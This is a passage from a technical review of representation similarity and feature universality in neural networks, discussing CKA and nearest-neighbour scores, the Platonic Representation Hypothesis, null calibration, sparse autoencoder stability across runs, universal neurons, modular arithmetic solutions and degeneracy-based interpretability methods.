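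The experiment also covered a narrower range of conditions than the original claim. All the networks had the same architecture, and each group shared one set of random reservoir connections. Every combination of settings started from the same four sets of bottleneck weights, and the calculation removed the effect of those starting weights before estimating Λ. The experiment therefore did not test whether networks with different random starts converge.

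## What representation similarity measurements show

Two trained networks can make the same predictions with different representations, so researchers have to measure how similar the representations are. They have several scores for this, which often disagree. Some scores are high even for unrelated representations, and the most popular one mostly reflects a few directions of activity.

### How the measures work

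To compare two networks, a researcher passes the same n inputs, such as 1,000 pictures, through both. At a chosen layer of the first network, each input produces a list of activities, one per neuron, which becomes a row of a matrix X. The second network's activities form a matrix Y, which can have a different number of columns. The researcher then subtracts each column's mean from every entry in that column.

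The most widely used score is centred kernel alignment (CKA). In its linear form,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. Each entry of XᵀY is proportional to the covariance between a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other, so the numerator is large if the two networks' activities vary together. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. Rotating a representation or multiplying it by a constant leaves the score unchanged, but stretching it in one direction does not. The two networks in the earlier matrix example compute the same function, yet their CKA is only 0.71 if their inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for the weighted sums of each network's activities that correlate best across the two networks, ignores stretching too and would give them a perfect score.

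Another approach is to compare neighbours. For each input i, let N_X(i) be the k inputs whose activity in the first network is most similar to that of i, and let N_Y(i) be the same for the second network. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of neighbours the networks have in common:

mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

This score depends only on which inputs are neighbours and ignores how far apart they are.

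A low CKA does not prove that two networks learned different things. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that the score can fall when one network merely duplicates a feature or represents it on a larger scale. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations can also lower the score. High scores need equally careful interpretation.

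### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2015, Li, Yosinski and colleagues asked whether different networks learn the same representations, and tried to match their neurons. Kornblith and colleagues introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) for such comparisons in 2019. In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text.

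Huh and colleagues' best-known test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, then checked whether each picture's ten nearest neighbours matched those of its caption. Better language models matched the vision models more closely. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) recount in *Back into Plato's Cave* that Huh and colleagues found only a weak trend with CKA and proposed the nearest-neighbour score instead.

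### Why unrelated representations can score well

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly because of their size. One cause is width, the number of neurons in a layer.

Suppose two unrelated representations each have d = 100 independent directions of variance 1, and a researcher compares them on n = 1,000 inputs. With unlimited data, every covariance between them would be zero. In a sample this small, the average squared covariance is about 1/1,000. There are 100 × 100 covariances, so their squares add up to about 10. The same sum within each representation is about 110, of which 100 comes from the variances and 10 from chance. CKA is therefore about 10/110, or 0.09, instead of 0. More generally,

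chance CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

With 1,000 directions the score would be 0.5, and with 8,000 it would be 0.89.

The size of this effect depends on how evenly the variance is spread across directions. If each direction has half the variance of the one before, an effective dimension of 3 replaces d in the formula. The chance score for 1,000 inputs is then only about 0.003, so width hardly inflates CKA.

Real networks show the effect. Gröger and colleagues compared vision models of different widths within the same family, always on 1,024 pictures, and found that the chance score rose with the models' total width (a correlation of 0.88). They proved that inflation also occurs when two networks are related. If the number of inputs stays fixed while the width grows, CKA approaches 1 however weak the true relationship is.

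The other cause is depth. Researchers often don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. With more pairs to choose from, the highest score rises by chance. The highest of 100 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.2 above it. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which weakens the effect, but chance still raises the scores of deeper networks more.

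Gröger and colleagues correct for both causes with null calibration. They shuffle the pairing of inputs, so that each picture goes with a random caption, and calculate the score again. After several hundred shuffles, they find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated version of a score s is

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125. If s is the best score over all layers, each shuffle also uses its best score over all layers.

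### Trends and levels of agreement

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the test of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which gave 204 pairs. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the score and the capability of the language model:

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
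| CKA with a formula that removes chance similarity | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (the mismatch left after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Most of the trend in the global measures disappeared, although 0.45 is still not close to zero. The trend in nearest neighbours stayed almost the same. Two unrelated representations share a fraction k/(n − 1) of their neighbours on average, which is about 1% for k = 10 and does not depend on width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Their correction barely weakens Huh and colleagues' main evidence, which was based on nearest neighbours.

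Models can agree with each other even if their agreement shows no trend with size. If calibrated CKA were 0.2 for every pair, from the smallest models to the largest, there would be no trend, but every pair would still share something. The actual results were close to this, since all 204 pairs scored significantly above the shuffled baseline on both CKA and nearest neighbours. Whether a retrained network will learn the same features depends on how much networks of a given kind agree, so the loss of the trend is not evidence that it will learn different ones.

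Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Brain*, found a different pattern in models trained on EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. They used recordings of six people watching a television series and ranked 14 EEG models by how well each model's activations predicted general properties of the signal. After calibration, the better EEG models had higher CKA with language models given descriptions of the scenes, but did not consistently share more nearest neighbours with them.

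Waehner and colleagues also had to change the calibration. Consecutive moments in a recording resemble each other, and shuffling destroys this resemblance, which sets the threshold too low, so they shifted one recording in time relative to the other instead. With so few models and people, the study is weak evidence for a general rule, but it suggests that local agreement is not always the part that grows.

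### Shared neighbours and shared distances

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that depend on them, so either difference could explain their result. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by constructing a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, the method joins all 1,024 items into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, then counts how many of the 1,023 links two networks share.

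For each of the same 204 pairs, the number of shared links was significantly above chance, and it generally rose with model size. Its rank correlation with the nearest-neighbour score was 0.968. You et al. conclude that networks also agree globally on which items are related.

However, the tree is less global than this suggests. A tree of this kind always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and two items at most can share such a link. At least 512 of the 1,023 links therefore join nearest neighbours, and these local links could explain much of the correlation.

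You and colleagues then reduced the credit for a shared link if its length differed between the two networks, after putting both sets of distances on a common scale. They repeated this with increasingly strict penalties:

| Penalty | Nearest-neighbour score that remained | Tree score that remained |
|---|---|---|
| A 10% difference in length costs 9% of the credit | 86% | 83% |
| A 10% difference costs 61% | 39% | 35% |
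| A 1% difference costs 63% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall, because the penalty can only remove credit. Judging from the figures, the lengths of shared links typically differ by roughly 10% to 20%, which is a poor match only by a strict standard. The rise in agreement with model size also flattened as the penalty became stricter, which is more informative than the drop in scores. More capable models are more alike in which items they group together, but there is much less evidence that they are more alike in the exact distances between items.

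Koepke and colleagues question how local the shared neighbours are. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may include things quite unlike it, because the collection has nothing closer. In a much larger collection, a vision model's nearest neighbours might be cars in the same pose, while a language model's might be captions about the same model of car. When they expanded the collection to 15 million items, the share of neighbours common to a vision model and a language model fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. The share stayed the same when they instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours. They infer that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

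They also tested, on 55 language models, whether more capable models agree more with vision models, as Huh and colleagues had found. When they measured capability with reasoning benchmarks, the newest models no longer followed this trend, and their agreement with vision models levelled off.

Agreement between models of the same kind held up much better in the expanded collections, where pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours. These comparisons matter more for predicting what a retrained network will learn, because retraining usually keeps the same type of data.

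### Untrained networks can be more alike

Shuffling shows how similar two unrelated representations would be, but not how similar two untrained networks would be. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared trained and randomly initialised versions of 14 language models from eight families, using 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.612 for the trained models and 0.864 for the randomly initialised ones.

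Width could account for some of this gap. A language model with 7 billion parameters typically has about 4,000 neurons per layer. By the formula above, unrelated representations with 4,000 equally important directions would score 0.83 on 800 inputs. Usama and Chang did not calibrate their scores. However, training can concentrate the variance in fewer directions, which would lower the chance score below 0.83.

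Width cannot explain the whole result, because the untrained models were also more similar than the trained ones by nearest-neighbour scores. The untrained models shared 59% of their five nearest neighbours, compared with 44% for the trained models and less than 1% expected by chance. Usama and Chang attribute the similarity to the architecture all these models share, and argue that training makes them less similar.

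Null calibration may not remove this kind of similarity. Gröger and colleagues found a calibrated CKA of zero between two unrelated random networks given the same inputs, but those inputs were random noise. Real texts resemble each other in length and vocabulary, and the representations of two untrained networks could both reflect those resemblances.

A high similarity score between trained networks is therefore poor evidence that they learned the same things, unless it exceeds the score between untrained networks. But a score below that baseline doesn't show that they learned different things. Untrained networks might represent a text's superficial properties in similar ways, while trained networks might represent its meaning in similar ways. The trained networks could then have learned more in common than their lower score suggests.

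In the trained models, CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before a probe could predict whether a model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the later layers. CKA was higher on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), although the opposite was true for mathematics problems. Some of these figures rest on very few inputs. CKA was 0.912 on the five problems that every model solved, but with only five inputs and thousands of equally important directions, unrelated representations would score above 0.99.

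Training can also make networks' representations more similar. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks of one design to predict what happens next in simulated environments, such as a maze or a table with a rope on it. Each network received its pictures through a different, fixed vision model. Most networks with transformer vision models shared more neighbours with a reference network after the tenth pass through the data than after the first. The network with a convolutional vision model remained dissimilar to the reference throughout.

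### CKA gives most weight to the largest directions

In the linear models that Mao and colleagues analysed, differences between runs disappear first in the directions where the inputs vary most. If hidden activity behaves the same way, sloppy model theory suggests that it should be most similar across networks in the few directions where it varies most, and less similar in the rest.

A high CKA looks like confirmation, but the formula itself favours those directions. Suppose the first representation has variance λᵢ along its i-th principal component, and uᵢ lists the positions of the n inputs along that component, scaled to length 1. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same for the second representation. Then

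CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ μⱼ²)

The term (uᵢ·vⱼ)² measures how well two components match, and the variances act as weights. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) accordingly describes CKA as very similar to CCA but with extra eigenvalue terms.

Suppose two networks each have ten components, and each component has half the variance of the one before. If the networks match perfectly on the first three and are unrelated on the other seven, their CKA is 0.98. If they match on the last seven and are unrelated on the first three, their CKA is 0.02. The average canonical correlation is 0.3 in the first case and 0.7 in the second.

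Variance can be far more concentrated than this in trained language models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the activity of Pythia-160M on 88 articles. In several middle layers, a single component accounted for about 93% of the variance, compared with 4% to 5% in untrained versions of the model. Two networks with such a layer would have a CKA above 0.999 even if they agreed only on that component.

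Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested how much of a representation CKA overlooks. They took the last layer of BERT and deleted its principal components, starting with the smallest. After each deletion they compared the result with the original, and counted the change as detectable once it exceeded a baseline level of dissimilarity. They also measured how well a probe could still extract information from what was left:

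| Measure | Share of components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| A weighted form of CCA | about 55% | 75% |

The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%, so CKA did not detect the loss of more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeated the test on an image classifier, using the difference between random starts as the baseline, and found that CKA did not detect the change until about 99% of the components were deleted.

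The same weighting affects comparisons between layers. In two LLaMA 2 chat models, *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the CKA between nearby layers closely followed the agreement of their top three components, but not that of their top ten.

CKA therefore cannot test the prediction from sloppy model theory. It can show that networks share their largest directions, but its score would be nearly the same whether or not they shared the smaller ones.

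### Agreement at different depths of the spectrum

A better test is to look at the smaller components separately. Koepke and colleagues came close to this with pictures from ImageNet and their captions. They kept only the top j components of each representation and compared how a vision model and a language model ranked the distances between all pairs of items. Agreement peaked at 0.75 with three components, which carried 80% of the weight in CKA, and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest.

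As Koepke and colleagues added the smaller components, each model's ranking kept getting closer to the ranking from its own full representation, so these components were not just noise. Vision and language models therefore both contain consistent detail in the smaller components, but they arrange it differently. One would expect this pattern from sloppy model theory, since agreement is best in a few directions of large variance.

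For models of the same kind, however, agreement stayed roughly level as the number of components grew. The smaller components evidently affect the distances enough to lower agreement between vision and language models, so the level curve suggests that models of the same kind share many of these components too. One explanation consistent with Premise 2 is that models trained on similar data agree much further down the spectrum than models trained on different kinds of data. But the experiment did not vary the training data alone, and because it added components cumulatively, it does not show how well any single component matches.

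*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) took 50 dimensions from each of 162 vision models and measured how consistently each dimension appeared in the other models. Some dimensions were common to models with different architectures, objectives and training data, while others were specific to particular models. The universal dimensions were interpretable and were good predictors of activity in the visual cortex of macaques and of which objects people judge to be similar.

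This is stronger evidence for shared content than an average score, because a few dominant directions cannot hide disagreement elsewhere. It still leaves some doubt about what the shared dimensions represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that correlations cannot settle what an internal state represents, since the state can correlate with several properties at once. For instance, a dimension that responds to photographs of dogs might represent dogs, fur or the parks in the background.

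To connect these results to sloppy model theory, researchers would need to compare each dimension's universality with its variance and with its effect on the network's predictions. Variance alone would not be enough because the directions in which a network's activity varies most need not be the ones that most affect its output, as in Qian and Pehlevan's memory networks.

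## Which individual features recur across separately trained networks

Similarity scores compare whole layers rather than the individual features that interpretability researchers study. Under Premise 4, two networks that share a representation also share the features in it. This can be false even if the two representations have exactly the same shape.

### The same geometry on different axes

Suppose a layer has two neurons. In one network, the first neuron is active for large objects and the second for red ones. In another network, the same pattern of activity is turned by 45°:

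| Object | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Neither large nor red | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Large only | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Red only | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Large and red | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

Every distance between objects is the same in both networks, so CKA and nearest-neighbour scores would be perfect. But no neuron in the second network represents size or colour by itself, because one neuron encodes their sum and the other their difference.

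One pair of axes sometimes fits the activity better than others. If few objects are both large and red, nearly all the points lie on two lines. Axes along those lines describe most objects with at most one non-zero number, while the rotated axes often need two. If the points formed a round cloud, every pair of axes would fit equally well, and we could not tell from the activity alone which features the network uses.

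### Neurons that recur

The simplest candidates for shared features are single neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated most strongly with it over 100 million tokens of text. Some neurons would match by chance because there were so many candidates, so they subtracted the highest correlation found after randomly rotating the activations in the other model's layers.

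Of the 98,304 neurons in a medium-sized model, 1,253 (about 1.3%) exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5, compared with about 4% in a smaller GPT-2. Most of these recurring neurons had a clear meaning, such as a particular word, a comma just before the current word, or a medical context. Eighteen of the 26 letters had a recurring neuron that responded to the letter and to words beginning with it.

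Recurring neurons had unusually large weights despite weight decay, so they probably do something useful. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that removing recurring neurons significantly raised the loss.

However, Gurnee and colleagues also found that recurring neurons were active less often than others. This is weak evidence against a link between how common a feature is and whether it recurs, because a neuron's frequency is a poor guide to a feature's frequency. A neuron that mixes several unrelated features is active whenever any of them is present.

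### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for axes on which few numbers are active at once. It is a small network that researchers train on the activity h of one layer in a larger network:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z is much longer than h. For example, if h has 768 entries, z might have 32,768. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h, while the function σ or an added penalty keeps most entries of z at zero. The common TopK version keeps only the k largest entries. Each entry of z has its own direction in the layer's activity, given by a column of W_dec. Researchers treat these directions as the layer's features and call the set a dictionary.

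Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different random initializations. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. Only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

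The share of features without a match fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings, so a single SAE can miss features that a person would recognise. One feature without a good match responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up a layer's activity but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

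### Unstable networks or unstable tools?

The two SAEs gave different results for the same layer of the same trained network, so variation between networks can't explain the difference. A forecast about retraining the network needs to separate that variation from variation between SAEs.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, made this separation with Pythia-160M and Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. For each Pythia feature, they found the feature with the most similar activity over a million tokens, under three conditions:

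| What changed | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the SAE | 0.81 |
| The SAE and Pythia's random seed | 0.76 |
| The SAE and the architecture | 0.74 |

Perfect agreement would score 1, so most of the shortfall occurred even when the network stayed the same. Retraining Pythia lowered the average by only another 0.05. This suggests that networks share more features than comparisons between SAEs imply. But the best matches were mostly simple features, such as a single word or punctuation mark. Features that a language model rated as more complex tended to match less well.

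SAEs can be unstable across training runs even when the true features are known. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, generated artificial data from 80 features and trained SAEs with room for 160. Each dictionary matched the true features well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but the dictionaries matched each other at only 0.77. With spare room, an SAE can represent the same feature in several ways, and the representation it learned differed between runs.

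The share of features that recur also depends on the SAE's settings. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70m and called a feature stable if it reappeared in each of two other runs. With k = 64, 64% of features were stable, but with k = 256 only 3% were. Many features at k = 256 were never active, but even of the active ones, only about 16% were stable.

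Good reconstruction does not guarantee stable features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the larger run, but only 2% of the features strictly matched, rising to 29% after 50 million tokens.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the others. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they occupied much the same subspace in every run.

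Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen in a simulation with 80 features that had independent directions and 20 more whose directions all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the first group almost every time, while features in the second group reappeared only about a quarter of the time. As with the rotated axes, the SAEs reliably found the plane but not the same directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

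But stable features are not just a product of the method. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply.

Some methods for comparing networks have the opposite bias, towards finding shared features. A crosscoder is an SAE that learns a single dictionary for two networks. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) explains that its training objective favours shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both networks' activity reduces the error twice. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) suggests that standard crosscoders overestimate how much two networks share when their activity differs substantially.

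*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) used adapters to translate the activity of four language models into a common space, then trained one SAE on all of them. For the same input, any two models had about 24 of their 32 active features in common, and a fifth model that the SAE had not been trained on matched them equally well. This shows that one SAE can describe several models. But the translation makes their activity more alike, so separate analyses of the models might not find the same features.

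Networks vary in ways that no SAE can explain. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that control which earlier words a transformer uses at each position. They trained up to 50 copies of each small transformer and matched heads across copies by the words they attended to. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity of the best matches was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Weight decay made heads considerably more stable, which fits the idea that penalizing large weights rules out some solutions.

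The activity passed between layers was more stable than the heads, so networks may compute similar information with different components. Heads in the middle layers were the least similar to others in the same layer. A head with many near-copies is easier to match, which could explain part of the difference between layers.

### Do stiffer features recur more often?

For sloppy model theory to predict features, stiffer features must recur more often. The theory defines stiffness for combinations of parameters, but one can extend it to a feature by imagining a dial g that multiplies the feature's contribution to its layer, with g = 1 in the trained network. The Fisher information for this dial is

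F = p · s

where p is the fraction of inputs on which the feature is active, and s is the average squared sensitivity of the log-probabilities to the dial on those inputs. A feature can therefore be stiff because it is common or because it has a large effect when it is active. The evidence covers frequency, the variance a feature explains, and its effect on the loss, each of which is only a rough substitute for F.

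Song, Muhamed and colleagues found a clear relationship with frequency in SAEs trained on Pythia-160M:

| Activations per million tokens | Number of features | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

Paulo and Belrose found a less consistent relationship between how often a feature was active and how many SAEs it appeared in. The most frequent features appeared in all nine of their SAEs and the rarest in only one, but in between, many features that appeared in only one SAE were active more often than those that appeared in all nine.

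Gerasimov and colleagues tested all three quantities. Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. To allow for this difference, they compared removing a set of stable features with removing four times as many unstable ones. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions. This is the best evidence for the relationship the theory needs, because frequency alone cannot explain the greater damage.

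Lim and colleagues measured how well different properties of a feature predict its stability. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature ranks above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing would give 0.5. Frequency scored only 0.61. The increase in reconstruction error after removing the feature, measured on tokens where it is active, scored 0.80. This increase reflects how much variance the feature explains when active, but not how much the model's predictions depend on it.

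The best single predictor of a feature's stability, at 0.82, was how close its direction is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Lim and colleagues had expected features in crowded regions to be less stable, because crowding seems to leave more freedom in choosing directions. Sloppy model theory might suggest the same if neighbouring features were active on the same inputs, since they could then compensate for one another, but Lim and colleagues found that they rarely were. Crowding predicted stability slightly better than the amount of variance a feature explained, and the theory gives no obvious reason to expect this.

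There is also an explanation of the link with frequency that does not involve stiffness. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model's activity is a sparse sum of fixed "atomic" features. They prove that, under certain conditions, a good dictionary of size m recovers every atomic feature whose frequency pᵢ satisfies

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant and T(m) is the combined frequency of all the features beyond the m most common ones. A larger dictionary leaves a smaller remainder, so it recovers rarer features too. By this account, common features recur because an SAE of limited size has room for them.

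Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two models that turn text into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) of size 4,096 reappeared in all five larger SAEs, up to size 131,072, and more common features were more likely to reappear. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For principal components, the overlap was at most 15% and usually about 1%. Most of the thousands of components compared had little variance, so the few largest could still have matched. But the comparison shows that sparse features can recur across datasets when most principal components do not.

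Most of this evidence comes from repeated analyses of the same network, so it shows which features SAEs find reliably. The few results from separately trained networks are mixed. Recurring neurons affect the loss, but Bali and colleagues found that in deeper layers, unstable attention heads mattered more than the other heads in the same layer. Heads are not features, but this result shows that the most important parts of a network need not be the most reproducible.

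No published study appears to have matched SAE features across separately trained networks and then tested whether the recurring ones explain more variance or affect the loss more. None appears to have compared a feature's recurrence with its Fisher information, either. Such a study would also need to check that matched features do the same thing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes checking this by comparing the effects of removing each feature in a matched pair, and reports that in the vision model DINOv2, a larger share of pairs passes this test in layer 11 than in layer 6.

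### Modular arithmetic

Small networks trained on modular addition are a difficult case for the theory. Adding modulo 12 works like adding hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2. The inputs have a flat spectrum, so their variances do not favour any feature.

Networks nevertheless find related solutions. As *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) recounts, earlier work found that transformers arrange the numbers in circles and then apply one of two algorithms. In the Clock algorithm, each number a becomes an angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network adds the angles with the identity

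cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. It then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. With one frequency and p = 113, the best wrong answer scores 0.998 compared with 1 for the right one. Combining several frequencies separates them more clearly.

The other algorithm, called Pizza, uses the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle:

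½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The Pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the points that represent a and b on a circle. This midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that networks switched sharply between the Clock and Pizza algorithms as their width and attention strength changed. Some networks also ran several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel. Networks can therefore share circular features but use them differently.

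The frequencies vary as well. If p is a prime number, the task cannot determine them. Multiplying every number by a nonzero k, modulo p, only relabels the numbers, and the addition table stays correct because ka + kb = k(a + b). But this relabelling turns a circle of frequency 1 into one of frequency k. If the training data include every sum equally often, they are the same before and after the relabelling, so they cannot favour one frequency over another. The choice must then come from the random initial weights or other randomness in training. If the network trains on only some of the sums, that sample could favour some frequencies.

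The frequencies play the same role here as the group's building blocks in *A Toy Model of Universality*, which also varied between networks.

A feature can be important to one network without recurring in others. A network that has learned frequencies 3, 17 and 40 depends on them for its answers, so its stiff directions should involve them. Another network with the same architecture and data might use 8, 25 and 51. Predicting the second network's features from the first network's stiff directions would then give the right family of features but the wrong frequencies.

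## What follows for interpretability

A forecast that is right only about the family of features, as in modular arithmetic, could still save interpretability researchers some work. The amount of work saved depends on which premises hold.

The most ambitious use would be to rank the features worth looking for, using the training data, before examining the network's internals. Large language models have far more features than anyone can inspect one by one, so researchers could use the ranking to decide where to start. This requires all four premises, because the calculation begins with the data and has to end with features inside the network.

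Researchers could also carry findings from one model to another. Someone who had worked out how a small model tracks brackets could expect to find the same features in a larger one. This requires Premises 2 and 3, and also Premise 4 if the finding concerns a particular feature. Since Premise 3 holds only for networks trained under similar pressures, researchers would still need to check each finding in the new model, but checking is easier than starting from nothing.

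Discarding detail requires only Premise 1 and the assumption that whatever hardly affects a network's predictions doesn't matter to the researcher. If most parameter combinations hardly affect the predictions, a description of the network can leave them out. Most existing methods based on curvature are designed to do this.

### Removing degenerate directions

A parameter direction is degenerate if moving along it leaves the network's function unchanged, or nearly so. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that such directions make networks harder to understand, because the weights contain details that play no part in the computation. To find them, they compare a network that has altered weights θ with the original network, whose weights are θ*:

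L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σₓ ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²

"Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability" defines the behavioural loss as the mean squared difference between a network's outputs and those of the trained network, whose parameters are θ*. Two networks that make different mistakes can have the same training loss, but the behavioural loss between them is above zero. At θ*, the Hessian of the behavioural loss is twice the Fisher matrix of a model whose outputs have Gaussian noise of variance 1, so its degenerate directions are the sloppy ones.

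The effective number of parameters can be defined as twice the learning coefficient, measured at a chosen level of loss instead of in the limit of zero loss. For example, a model might have a single weight w and the loss c²w² + w⁴. If c = 0.1, the two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where each is 0.0001. The weight counts as half a parameter at much higher losses, where the w⁴ term dominates, and as one parameter at much lower losses. As in the models from systems biology, the number of parameters that matter depends on the precision needed.

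Bushnaq and colleagues identify three structures that create degenerate directions:

- Dependent activity: if two neurons always have the same activity on the training data, the next layer depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights. If the next layer has 1,000 neurons, this frees 1,000 weight combinations.
- Dependent gradients: if two neurons always have the same effect on the output, raising a weight into one and lowering the matching weight into the other has no first-order effect.
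- Synchronised neurons: if two neurons that output either zero or their input are active on exactly the same inputs, they act like part of a linear layer. Within limits, one can mix their weights as the matrix Q did in the earlier two-neuron example.

Their proposed remedy, the interaction basis, removes the dependent activity and the dependent gradients by choosing new axes for each layer:

1. Find the principal components of the layer's activity, drop those with no variance, and rescale the others to equal variance.
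2. Measure how strongly each remaining direction affects the network's output, averaged over the data. Rotate the axes so that these effects are uncorrelated, and drop any axis with no effect.
3. Scale each axis by the size of its effect.

The resulting axes stay the same under any invertible linear change to the layer, unless two directions affect the output equally. They would therefore undo the matrix Q, as long as the two inputs in that example had different variances. The procedure also gives a rule for getting from curvature to directions in a layer's activity, which Premise 4 requires.

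However, these directions need not be recognisable features. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tested a version that measures effects on the next layer instead of the final output. On small networks trained on modular addition and CIFAR-10, it isolated the directions that matter for the computation better than principal components did. On two language models, GPT2-small and Tinystories-1M, its features were no more interpretable than principal components. This may be because the method can find at most as many features as a layer has neurons, whereas sparse autoencoders look for many more.

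### Splitting the weights into parts

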